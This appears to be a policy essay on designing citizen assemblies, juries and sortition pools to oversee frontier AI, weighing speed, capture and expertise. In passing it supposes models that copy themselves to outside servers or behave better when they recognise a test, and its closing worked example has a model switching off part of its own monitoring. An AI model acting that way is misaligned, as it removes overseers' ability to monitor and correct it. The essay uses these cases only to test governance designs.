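The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a test of small puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People could solve all of them. In March 2026 the best AI systems scored below 1 per cent. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also from ARC Prize, reports that GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 per cent on the standard test setup by 3 September. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3 per cent on the same setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quoted.

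Suppose the European panel had been studying how capable AI was becoming. When recruitment began in May, the benchmark's paper still reported a score below 1 per cent. Before the first session, a model had scored above 60 per cent. Any briefing written in the spring would have needed rewriting before members read it, and again before the final vote.

A puzzle score doesn't measure danger, though, and much of what the panel might have discussed would still have applied after the change. A view about how much risk of mass casualties is acceptable, for example, doesn't depend on which model is ahead. But advice that assumed models were bad at unfamiliar tasks would have been useless by September.

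New models also arrive quickly. ARC Prize published its results for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) was discussing the next version on 18 November, about eleven weeks later. The European panel's deliberations, which lasted just over nine weeks, would have fitted into that gap, but the whole process, including recruitment, would have taken more than twice as long as the gap. The most harmful delay in reviewing models is the time taken to convene a panel, which a body with serving members can avoid.

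The gap may shrink. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models now improve roughly twice as fast as before, largely because AI has taken on more of the work. Kornbluh, a former American ambassador to the OECD, now campaigns for stronger AI laws.

Legal deadlines are shorter still. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York will require reports within 72 hours. These deadlines apply to companies and require only a report, so a citizen body would not have to meet them. The American government's voluntary framework is more relevant because it allows officials up to 30 days with a model before its wider release, during which someone could form a judgement.

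Thirty days is tight for lay people but possible. Three sessions on consecutive weekends, Friday to Sunday, would take 17 days. Oregon's panels now review a ballot measure in four days, but their task is easier because the text of a measure is public and fixed well beforehand, and its supporters and opponents arrive with their arguments ready. An AI developer may still be changing its model during the final month. The nearest equivalent would be for staff and outside evaluators to prepare opposing cases before the members arrive, so they would need earlier access to the model.

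A permanent body would also face a backlog of reviews. If five developers each released a major model every eleven weeks, there would be about 24 releases a year, and at three weekends each the reviews would fill about 71 weekends. Splitting a council of 100 into four juries of 25 would still leave each person with about 18 weekends a year. Members could be paid to meet on weekdays, but people with less secure jobs would then find it harder to serve. No plausible body of part-time citizens could review every release, so anyone designing one to review releases must choose which ones matter enough to review.

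### Elected legislatures are slow too

Legislatures would miss most of these dates as well. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, 40 months after the Commission proposed it in April 2021. ChatGPT appeared about halfway through that period, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models that the proposal had barely covered. In California, a first attempt to regulate frontier developers began in February 2024 and ended with the governor's veto that September. Its successor, SB 53, took effect in January 2026.

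Expert agencies aren't much quicker when they have to set standards from scratch. Senator Mark Kelly's plan, which Kornbluh describes, would have scientific, defence and health agencies classify the hazards of AI and the safeguards each level requires. It gives them six months, as long as the European panel took from the start of recruitment to its final vote.

Legislatures can act very fast when they agree that they must. In March 2020 the British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in less than a week. It could do so because its members were already in office, with staff and procedures, and civil servants had drafted the text. This is an argument for a permanent citizen body over a series of temporary ones. But legislatures leave most urgent decisions to ministers and regulators, so the comparison answers the objection that citizens are too slow only if they can delegate in the same way.

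### Which tasks can wait

*What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* is an August 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing good as effectively as possible. It distinguishes four tasks by how urgent they are: stating values, diagnosing a technical incident, choosing an emergency response, and reviewing afterwards whether institutions behaved properly.

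According to the post, assemblies are exceptionally well suited to stating values, because deciding how much risk a society will bear takes reflection and doesn't usually involve working out what has just gone wrong. Its example is the French climate convention, which turned a distant emissions target into proposals while debating who should carry the burden. The convention took eight and a half months, which did no obvious harm to a target set for 2030. The same period would matter more for AI if the values depended on facts about current systems, and people's values may also shift as they use the technology. An assembly that stated its values once and then dissolved would have no way to notice such changes.

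The objection is almost entirely right about diagnosing incidents. If a model has started copying itself to outside servers, somebody has to find out within hours how it got there and whether it is still running. Few lay people could do this, and sharing the details widely could create an information hazard. The post rules assemblies out of this work, and no safeguard seems likely to make them suited to it.

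Reviews of conduct can take time, and in other fields they routinely do. The US National Transportation Safety Board typically takes one to two years to investigate a plane crash, and its findings still apply because airlines go on flying similar aircraft. By the time an AI incident is reviewed, nobody may be using the model involved, but the company's habits, such as how soon it reports incidents to the authorities, are likely to outlast the model.

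Choosing an emergency response is harder to classify because it is urgent but also requires a judgement about how far officials may go, such as whether they may switch off a system that hospitals rely on. The post proposes that an assembly set the limits in advance and that officials act within them.

The post's list doesn't include approving a particular release, the decision most people think of when they hear "oversight". A release review needs a diagnosis of what the model can do and a value judgement about whether that is acceptable, both before a date the company chooses. The 30-day calculation suggests that serving members could sometimes make the value judgement in time if specialists had already finished the diagnosis.

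### Limits agreed in advance

A citizen body could spend months wording a rule such as "no company may release a model that gives a beginner substantial help in making a biological weapon". Once the body adopted the rule, a regulator could apply it to each new model in days. This addresses the timing problem well for dangers that people can foresee.

It also shifts considerable power to whoever applies the rule. "Substantial help" is a matter of degree, and a regulator under pressure might read it generously. Members could limit this by attaching worked examples, such as three imagined test results with the decision they would want for each. A permanent body could also review a few of the regulator's decisions every year and tighten the wording where it disagreed.

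Unforeseen dangers are a deeper problem. A panel that set limits a few years ago would probably have relied on test results, without considering that a model might recognise a test and behave better during it. Its limits would still look sensible but would protect nobody. Advance limits therefore need a rule for cases they don't mention. One option is to let officials act first, but have their action lapse soon unless another body approves it. French law does this for a state of emergency, which the cabinet can declare alone but which can't last beyond twelve days unless parliament passes a law. Similarly, an official could suspend a model for 30 days, and only a citizen jury could extend the suspension.

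Such a jury could meet in time only if its members were already serving and had been briefed on the basics. It would also place the burden sensibly, since a wrongly suspended developer would lose a month at most, and an official who wanted a longer suspension would have to persuade ordinary people with evidence. The jury would still need to see enough of that evidence to judge it.

### Triggers that recall the body

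A body that set limits last year also needs to know when to reconsider them. Frazier's plan leaves this to CAISI, which would reconvene the Council if new capabilities made a constitution inadequate. CAISI has a budget of about $10 million a year, according to Kornbluh, and belongs to a department that answers to the president. If the government didn't want the Council to reconvene, it could avoid finding that a constitution had become inadequate.

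An automatic trigger, such as a law requiring the body to meet whenever a model passes a certain score on a certain test, avoids that problem. But the ARC-AGI-3 results show that such a rule could easily go wrong, because scores can depend heavily on how the test is run. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard setup, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. With an adapter made for OpenAI's models it scored 99.9 per cent, and 96.7 per cent even with its reasoning turned off, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8 per cent on the standard setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low scores partly to the test software and reports a threefold gain from letting the model retain its earlier reasoning and condense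 it when it grew long.

If the trigger had been 90 per cent, GPT-6 Astra would have set it off on one setup and missed it by a wide margin on the other. The law would have to specify the setup, and the safest choice is probably whichever publicly available tools produce the highest score, since users will find those tools too. Another problem is that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 per cent with the adapter in November, so this benchmark can no longer show whether a later model tested that way is more capable.

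Cruder triggers would be useful alongside test scores. The body could meet on fixed dates, after any incident above a certain severity, or when a third of its members request it. Fixed dates are hard to manipulate, and members can plan around them. The Paris assembly follows a calendar when it comments on the city's annual budget.

Triggers that go off too often bring back the queue of reviews. If they go off too rarely, members forget their briefing between meetings and, because terms are staggered, some have never sat through a case. A yearly rehearsal on an invented incident would help with both problems by showing how quickly the body could gather and giving newcomers some practice.

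### Landemore's three stages

Landemore proposes starting with a poor process and improving it, because there may not be time for a good one. The plan, published in August 2026, would produce a global constitution for AI in three stages.

In the first stage, AI models would interview very large numbers of people through services such as ChatGPT and Gemini, asking what they want the technology to do and what it must never do. Within months, the models would draft a short statement, which could show where regions disagree, for instance over data privacy. In the second stage, people would deliberate with each other online in real time, with AI facilitators, and correct the draft. The third stage would be local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible. A global assembly would then ratify, amend or replace the earlier versions.

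The result would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but governments and campaigners have cited for decades. A government that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or advanced chips. If AI develops faster than expected, the world would at least have a first draft.

Landemore concedes that the first stage would have limited legitimacy because AI users aren't a fair sample of humanity, but points out that the men who wrote early constitutions left out women, and later generations corrected this. The comparison is honest but not very comforting, because the corrections often took more than a century. The first draft could also become the starting point for every later argument, leaving the slower stages to edit a text they would never have written. Landemore hopes the later stages will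 take over before this happens, which would be more likely if the first draft expired on a fixed date.

### Tests of faster deliberation

Part of the evidence for the first stage comes from Anthropic, which in 2025 used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages in a single week. Landemore cites this as proof that the method scales. But the interviewees were all customers of one company and none heard the others' views, so the exercise is closer to a detailed survey than to deliberation.

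Meta's 2022 forum on bullying in virtual reality came closer. Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries discussed the question online in small groups, which suggests that thousands of people can deliberate at the same time, although each heard only a few others.

The most careful test of AI as a mediator is Google DeepMind's *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024), which recruited 5,734 people in all. In small groups, each person wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted statements that it predicted the whole group would support. The members ranked them and criticised the winner, which the model then revised. Members preferred the model's statement to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. Their views also moved somewhat closer together.

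A preference of 56 to 44 is modest, and the human mediators were ordinary participants with a cash incentive, not trained facilitators. The experiment also used questions that people could answer from general knowledge. Members of an AI oversight body would first have to learn technical evidence, and the AI mediator does not shorten that step.

The European panel had 57 days without a meeting between its first and last sessions. Staff used them to sort ideas and prepare the next session, while the members went back to their jobs. A model could do much of the sorting overnight. Even if that allowed sessions on consecutive weekends, the panel would save 49 days out of 184, and the 17 weeks before the first session would remain. A body whose members are already serving saves more time than one with good software, though a body can have both.

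Software helps more with volume. Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to analyse over 4,000 long responses about a disputed piece of land, according to *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026). Weinberg, who writes for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, doubts that a city could have done this by hand.

Weinberg also warns that the wish to handle more input faster works against the slow thinking that makes deliberation valuable. A government that ran 50,000 responses through a model in 48 hours to meet a deadline might get a tidy report without anyone having understood anyone else. Weinberg proposes that participants be able to see how a tool classified their contributions and object, and that public bodies use a tool only if independent testers find that it preserves rare opinions about as well as human summarisers do. These checks are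 sensible, especially given the biases already found in such models, but each takes up some of the time the software saves.

None of these exercises timed an AI-assisted assembly against an ordinary one on the same question, so claims about how much faster AI makes deliberation are still estimates.

### Changing the pace of AI

Landemore and Tang answered this objection in September 2026 by arguing that if AI is moving too fast for people to govern it, people should have a say in how fast it moves. They start from the fact that the race continued even though the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had both just called for a slower pace and more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked Washington to support an international slowdown.

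They explain this with the stag hunt, a problem that game theorists take from Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Any one of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and then the others get nothing. They all prefer the stag, but they go after hares when they stop trusting each other. In this analogy, the stag is a frontier that advances slowly enough to be safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

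Trust is harder to keep when there are more rivals. Let the stag be worth *S* to each hunter and the hare *H*. If each of the *m* other hunters stays with probability *p*, independently of the rest, a hunter should stay when *pᵐS* is greater than *H*. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth three times as much as a lead. With one rival, a company should wait if it thinks the rival is more than 33 per cent likely to wait too. With four rivals, it should wait only if it thinks each is more than 76 per cent likely to do so.

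Landemore and Tang conclude that the players need assurance more than coercion, and that assurance requires verification and a witness everyone believes. Outside evaluators could do the verification, but they depend on the companies for access, so the witness would be an independent citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity.

The argument depends on the race being a stag hunt. If a company or government would rather be ahead than share a slowdown, it is in a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is the best choice whatever the others do, and a trusted witness would only report that everyone was racing. The chief executives' statements fit the stag hunt, although the executives gave up nothing by making them. It is less clear that governments see the race this way. Kornbluh reports that President Trump said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology,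 which sounds like a preference for racing over a shared slowdown.

Timing is also a problem because somebody would have to convene the assembly while the AI race was still on, and a global assembly is probably the slowest kind to convene. The 2021 Global Assembly on the climate crisis brought together 100 people from around the world and met online from October to December, so it was still deliberating when the United Nations summit it hoped to influence ended in November. An assembly would do better to start with a pace that several companies had already promised to keep and judge whether they were doing so.

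### When delay helps

Some supporters of citizens' assemblies think some slowness is useful. DemocracyNext suggests that deliberation might "slow things down just enough" for decisions to gain legitimacy and take safety into account. Many Americans seem to want something similar. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 63 per cent favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction to allow time for safeguards. People often support a pause in a poll without having considered its drawbacks, such as delayed medical advances or a lead for foreign competitors. An assembly's purpose would be to weigh those drawbacks.

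Slow deliberation by a citizen assembly delays an AI model only if the developer must wait for the assembly to finish before releasing it. Otherwise, it delays only the safeguard, and the developer benefits from every extra session. Most existing assemblies can delay only safeguards, because they advise on new rules while the old ones stay in force.

Kornbluh wants laws that set firm deadlines for regulators and default rules that take effect automatically if they miss them, as Congress did for hazardous waste. A law on citizen oversight could do the same. American drug regulation sets different defaults for testing and sale. A company may start testing a new drug in people 30 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration objects, but it may not sell the drug until the agency approves it. A similar law for AI could let most models go ahead after 30 days and hold back only those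 that had set off a trigger, so that a slow panel would not delay every harmless update.

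## Alternative designs and conflicts between safeguards

A citizen body that has only 30 days to judge a model needs staff who can prepare the case before the members arrive. The more of these staff it employs, the more its members depend on them. With other safeguards too, a change that addresses one objection often strengthens another.

### Safeguards that weaken each other

Longer terms preserve knowledge but give lobbyists more time. *Legislature by Lot* (Gastil and Wright, 2019) proposes filling one house of a parliament by lottery. In early versions of the plan, members served for five years, or for two with an option to renew. Owen and Smith (2018), in *Sortition, Rotation and Mandate*, object that longer-serving members could keep the committee seats they liked best, so a lobbyist would need to win over only a few people. Courant, in a chapter of Gastil and Wright's book, notes that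 every political system based on sortition has so far used short terms and regular rotation. There is therefore no direct evidence of how members chosen by lottery would behave over longer terms.

Shorter terms can leave members more dependent on facilitators and staff. Bagg argues in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption* that if the work stays just as complicated, members who serve more briefly will rely even more on how facilitators present it. In *The European Citizens' Assembly*, Berg, Chwalisz and colleagues (2023) want a standing assembly that learns over time, with members who leave after a few months. But if members leave that quickly, most of what the assembly learns will stay with its staff and in its files.

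An AI overseer would find it hard to protect its technical staff from capture, because anyone who can interpret a developer's training logs could probably earn several times as much working for the developer. The law could bar staff from joining a developer for two years after they leave, but fewer good candidates would then apply.

Vetting lets members read more of the files but narrows who can serve, and frequent rotation means more people need vetting. Designers can let a small sub-panel see the files while everyone else works from summaries, but this gives lobbyists a reason to focus on those few members.

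Statutory funding stops a hostile government from cutting off the body's money, but it also removes one of the few ways elected politicians can restrain its unelected members. A reasonable compromise would be to guarantee the money but let legislators change the body's powers by an ordinary vote. Politicians who disliked a ruling would then have to argue openly for reducing those powers, although a determined majority could still succeed, as one did in Madrid.

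Bagg's proposed solution is to give citizens a narrower task. Randomly selected people would serve on "citizen oversight juries" for a few days or weeks and answer one yes-or-no question, such as whether officials had favoured a private company at the public's expense. Advocates for each side would present the evidence, so jurors would depend less on neutral staff. A jury overseeing AI development might decide whether a developer had broken its promise to report serious incidents within three days.

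This works well for reviewing conduct but not for setting general limits on risk, where the hard part is deciding what to ask. Bagg also worries that another body able to block decisions could protect the status quo. For AI, the effect depends on which decisions a jury may review. A jury that could overturn a regulator's approval of a model would add caution, but one that could overturn a restriction would give developers another chance to escape it.

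### Fishkin's case for short panels

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, developed the Deliberative Poll, in which a random sample of people answer a questionnaire, briefly discuss the subject and question experts, and then answer the questionnaire again. In *Random Assemblies for Lawmaking?* (2018), he argues that similar panels should have an official role in making laws. They would meet briefly rather than sit as a full-time chamber, either to narrow the agenda before lawmakers begin work or to give final approval afterwards.

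Fishkin has three objections to a permanent chamber. Its members would lack technical expertise. Companies might bribe them or promise them jobs. They might also stop deliberating and start behaving like politicians, forming factions and meeting lobbyists. In a short panel, by contrast, the organisers can ensure that members listen to each other and hear both sides.

*Fishkin* (2018), a post on the sortition blog Equality by Lot, replies that a shorter panel depends more on experts because it has less time to compare their claims. It argues that Fishkin's panels need little expertise only because organisers settle the technical matters in advance and leave members to choose between a few options. The post is right that this gives organisers a lot of power. The arrangement may still be acceptable for general limits on AI risk if people with opposing views draft the options. It works badly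 for reviewing a company's conduct, where members have to decide whether to believe the technical account.

In Club Troppo's *Citizens' chambers*, the economist Nicholas Gruen responds to the point about bribery by arguing that career politicians are at least as easy to corrupt, because companies already reward them with jobs when they leave office. He recalls that Australian senators from tiny parties, who had reached parliament almost by accident, resisted political inducements better than career politicians did.

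Even if Gruen is right about politicians, Fishkin is comparing a lasting chamber with a short panel, not with a parliament. Equality by Lot answers Fishkin better by arguing that anyone who wanted to corrupt a short panel would approach its organisers. There are fewer organisers than members, so an auditor can check the organisers' finances more easily, but a company that corrupted one organiser could influence every panel that person ran.

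Gruen also doubts that factions would do much harm, since members would still be trying to persuade undecided colleagues. He would let members deal with factions and unequal speaking time themselves. However, minority members of NICE's Citizens Council spoke less even with facilitators present, which is a reason for caution.

Gruen suggests starting with an advisory chamber that would lapse at the end of each parliament unless legislators renewed it, and extending its powers as evidence accumulated. This is a sensible way to run an experiment, but it gives little protection to a body that oversees powerful companies, because its opponents could let it lapse.

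### A pool of citizens and a jury for each task

Owen and Smith would keep service short but make the institution permanent. They propose a pool of about 6,000 citizens, the number that Athens drew each year for its courts. The whole pool would meet only for training. For each new task, organisers would draw members by lot, divide them into assemblies of 150 to 300 people, and assign issues to the assemblies by a second lottery. An assembly would sit for up to about 25 days, and its members would skip the next round. A new pool would take over every one to two years. Owen and Smith would prefer service to be compulsory, with exemptions like those for jury duty.

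The extra lottery makes it much harder to corrupt members in advance. A company needs 51 votes to control a chamber of 100. To be reasonably sure of a majority on a jury that organisers haven't yet drawn, it would have to bribe about half the pool, or 3,000 people.

A large pool also solves the workload problem. With 24 major releases a year, juries of 25 would require 600 people annually. Over two years, only a fifth of the pool would serve, most of them once.

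But the pool also makes secrets harder to keep. If each person had a 1 per cent chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be more than 99 per cent among 600 jurors, compared with about 10 per cent for a sub-panel of ten. Many leaks would be trivial, and each juror would know about only one model, but a developer could reasonably object. The safest response would be to show jurors only the documents that bear directly on their question.

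The staff remain a weak point. An independent office would select facilitators by lot and appoint an advisory board to supervise the briefing material and the choice of experts. Owen and Smith admit that special interests could capture this office, but think that assigning jurors and facilitators at random would reduce the risk. This seems too optimistic, because the same office would appoint the board for every case.

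A pool that meets only for training can't choose its own subjects, and Owen and Smith don't want it to. When members compete to get their own issues onto the agenda, they form alliances, and those who lose may put less effort into the rest of their work. Owen and Smith knew of no body chosen by lot that had set an agenda effectively. In their later proposal for Europe, they suggest that former jurors could choose subjects for new juries, as they do in Ostbelgien.

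### Separate bodies for separate tasks

Bouricius (2013) argues in *Democracy Through Multi-Body Sortition* that no single body chosen by lottery can reconcile all its designers' aims. For instance, frequent rotation protects against corruption but prevents members from becoming familiar with the subject. He proposes using several bodies, each with terms that suit its task.

| Body | Who serves | For how long | Task |
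| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agenda Council | Willing people chosen by lottery | Unspecified | Choose the subjects |
| Interest Panels | Volunteers, about 12 to a panel | One subject | Draft proposals |
| Review Panels | Perhaps 150 willing people chosen by lottery | About three years, with overlapping terms | Hear experts and turn the drafts into a final bill |
| Policy Juries | At least 400 people, required to serve | A few days, for one bill | Hear both sides and vote in secret |
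| Rules Council | People chosen by lottery, perhaps former members | Limited term | Set procedures for the other bodies |
| Oversight Council | People chosen by lottery | Unspecified | Check the staff for bias and dismiss them if necessary |

The people who draft the law therefore have time to learn, and lobbyists have little time to reach the jurors who make the final decision. A company might spend two years befriending members of a Review Panel, but it would still need the votes of several hundred strangers. Because the ballot is secret, the company couldn't check how a bribed juror voted. The jurors do not discuss the bill among themselves, which Bouricius hopes will stop confident speakers from swaying the rest.

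The Oversight Council is the most useful part of Bouricius's design for a citizen body overseeing AI. Bouricius would probably let the council hire and fire staff, which is a much stronger safeguard than a right to complain.

Bouricius cites ancient Athens as a precedent, saying that the Council of 500 set the agenda for the citizen assembly, but Owen and Smith think the assembly set its own agenda. Ostbelgien provides better evidence that one lottery body can choose subjects for another, although politicians there have since taken back part of the agenda. No government appears to have tried the full set of bodies that Bouricius proposes.

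The volunteers who draft proposals would be the easiest to capture. Developers could encourage their employees to join dozens of Interest Panels, while few other people would have the time or knowledge to compete. Bouricius expects the later bodies to reject bad drafts, but a jury that rejects a weak safety rule is left with no rule. It would also be hard to hold anyone responsible, because each of the six bodies could blame another.

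Elected politicians could draft the bills instead. *Addressing the Limitations of Election and Sortition With Jury-Based Deliberative Democracy* (2025), posted on Equality by Lot, proposes that legislators put forward competing bills and large random juries choose between them. Voters could then remove the legislators who wrote the bills, but they might have no good option if the AI industry had influenced every party.

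### Guerrero's single-issue legislatures

Alexander Guerrero, the philosopher who thinks responsiveness matters more than accountability, would replace elected legislatures with bodies chosen by lottery, each dealing with one subject, such as farming or health. In 2014 he proposed 300 members per body, with 100 replaced every year, according to The Dish's *Legislation By Lotto* (2014). His recent book raises the number to 450 and imagines 20 such legislatures, according to Niko Kolodny's review *Lottocracy* in Boston Review.

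Members would serve for three years, and only those in their second or third year would choose which proposals to consider, giving newcomers a year to learn how the legislature worked. Experienced members would also supervise the selection of experts, some of whom might be chosen at random. Guerrero would pay members $100,000 a year or 10 per cent more than their usual income, whichever was higher.

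This arrangement keeps more knowledge among the members than the other designs. With three overlapping groups, members would have served an average of one year just after each intake and two years just before the next. Both figures are twice those in Ostbelgien's original system.

Kolodny, a philosopher at Berkeley, argues that special interests would dominate the agenda because few other people would have the time and money to prepare proposals. An industry could also submit so many proposals that stricter rules got lost among them. People who cared about several subjects would want an organisation to follow all 20 legislatures for them, and it would soon function as a political party. He also doubts that high pay would produce a representative body, since someone with inherited wealth could leave home for three years more easily than someone who runs a small shop or cares for a sick grandparent.

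Kolodny's strongest objection is to the three-year terms in Guerrero's proposal. If Guerrero's protections against bribery work, Kolodny argues, there is little reason for the limit, and the lottery could pick people at 18 to serve for life. If they don't work, three years already gives lobbyists plenty of time. Guerrero could reply that the protections partly work and that three years is a compromise, but there is no evidence that it is the right one.

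Dividing government by subject also raises questions of jurisdiction. AI affects jobs, defence and electricity prices, so somebody would have to decide whether a dispute about data centres belonged to the AI legislature or the energy one. Bagg warns that staff would settle such questions out of public view. The problem is smaller for a body that only oversees developers, because it doesn't have to divide a national budget between AI and hospitals.

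### One incident, three designs

To compare the designs, suppose a developer's own engineers are using a model that has been switching off part of its monitoring for three days. Ten months earlier, the company had promised citizen overseers that someone would check monitoring alerts every day, but nobody did. An official suspends the model for 30 days, and only a citizen body can extend that. Specialists work out what went wrong. The citizens must decide whether to extend the suspension and whether the company broke its promise.

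Three bodies could take the case:

- a permanent chamber of 100 people who serve for two years, with a quarter replaced every six months;
- a jury of 150 drawn from a pool of 6,000 that changes every two years;
- a temporary panel of 150 that the government starts to recruit after the incident.

The table compares the designs as if each had the same legal right to documents. Its labels show whether an entry rests mainly on evidence from real institutions or on reasoning.

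| | Permanent chamber | Pool with juries | Temporary panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who knows the history | 50 to 75 members heard the promise (reasoning) | About four jurors at most, plus the staff (reasoning) | No members; the panel relies on records and witnesses (reasoning) |
| Who may see the files | Ten members drawn by lot, who report to the rest (reasoning) | Jurors see selected documents (evidence from American trials, which involve fewer people) | Probably a few members, after checks that start late (reasoning) |
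| Who prepares the evidence | A secretariat that knows the company (evidence from other permanent bodies) | A permanent office that jurors meet for the first time (reasoning) | A newly assembled team with wide discretion (evidence from France) |
| Time to a decision | About 24 days (reasoning) | About 31 days, or 24 with a jury on standby (reasoning) | About 136 days (evidence for recruitment, reasoning for the sessions) |
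| Who answers for the result | Members can explain it, but voters can't remove them (evidence from existing bodies) | The office answers for the procedure, and nobody clearly answers for the verdict (reasoning) | The minister who convened the panel (evidence from France, where the government had to respond) |

The figure of four jurors applies if an earlier jury of 150 heard the promise and its members then returned to the same pool, in which case about four of them would be on the new jury by chance. If a new pool had replaced that one since then, there would probably be none.

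The times assume three sessions on consecutive weekends, which take 17 days. The chamber's members get a week's notice. Jurors from the pool get two weeks because they have to arrange time off work and childcare, so they finish one day after the suspension expires. The organisers could avoid this delay by drawing a standby jury every month and keeping the jurors' names secret. The estimate for the temporary panel uses the 17 weeks that the European Citizens' Panel needed before its first session. A government could recruit faster in an emergency, but it would have to finish within about two weeks to meet the deadline.

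The temporary panel is therefore useless for the suspension, though it could still review the company's conduct afterwards. One advantage is that voters can hold an elected minister responsible for convening it and for the response. But the minister could also protect the company by not convening a panel, which is one reason Berg and colleagues want a standing assembly.

The chamber does best on speed and memory, but the company has had months to get to know its members, and the chamber has to trust the ten who read the files. The jury is much harder to lobby and can judge the broken promise almost as well, if someone tells it about the promise. Under this design, the permanent office does this, and the jurors don't know its staff well enough to notice if the staff leave something out.

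The evidence is strongest for temporary panels, because governments have run hundreds of them. A pool of several thousand citizens with a jury for each task has hardly existed since ancient Athens, so its faults are less well known. None of the entries comes from a real AI incident.

The best arrangement would probably combine the pool with a small standing council of former jurors. The council would keep the list of companies' promises and supervise the staff, as Bouricius's Oversight Council does, but would not vote on cases. In the example, it would tell the standby jury about the broken promise on the first day, and the company and its critics could dispute its account. The jury would decide whether to extend the suspension for a fixed period, after which a minister or regulator would have to decide what to do next and give reasons.

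The company would still have some reason to lobby the council, since it might persuade a former juror to describe the broken promise as a misunderstanding. But it would also have to convince jurors whose names it didn't know. Council members would need terms of perhaps two years to be useful, and longer terms bring back, to a lesser degree, the problem that time to learn is also time to be lobbied. A country would also have to pay for a pool, a council and a permanent office, when Oregon struggled to pay for a few panels of about 20 people.
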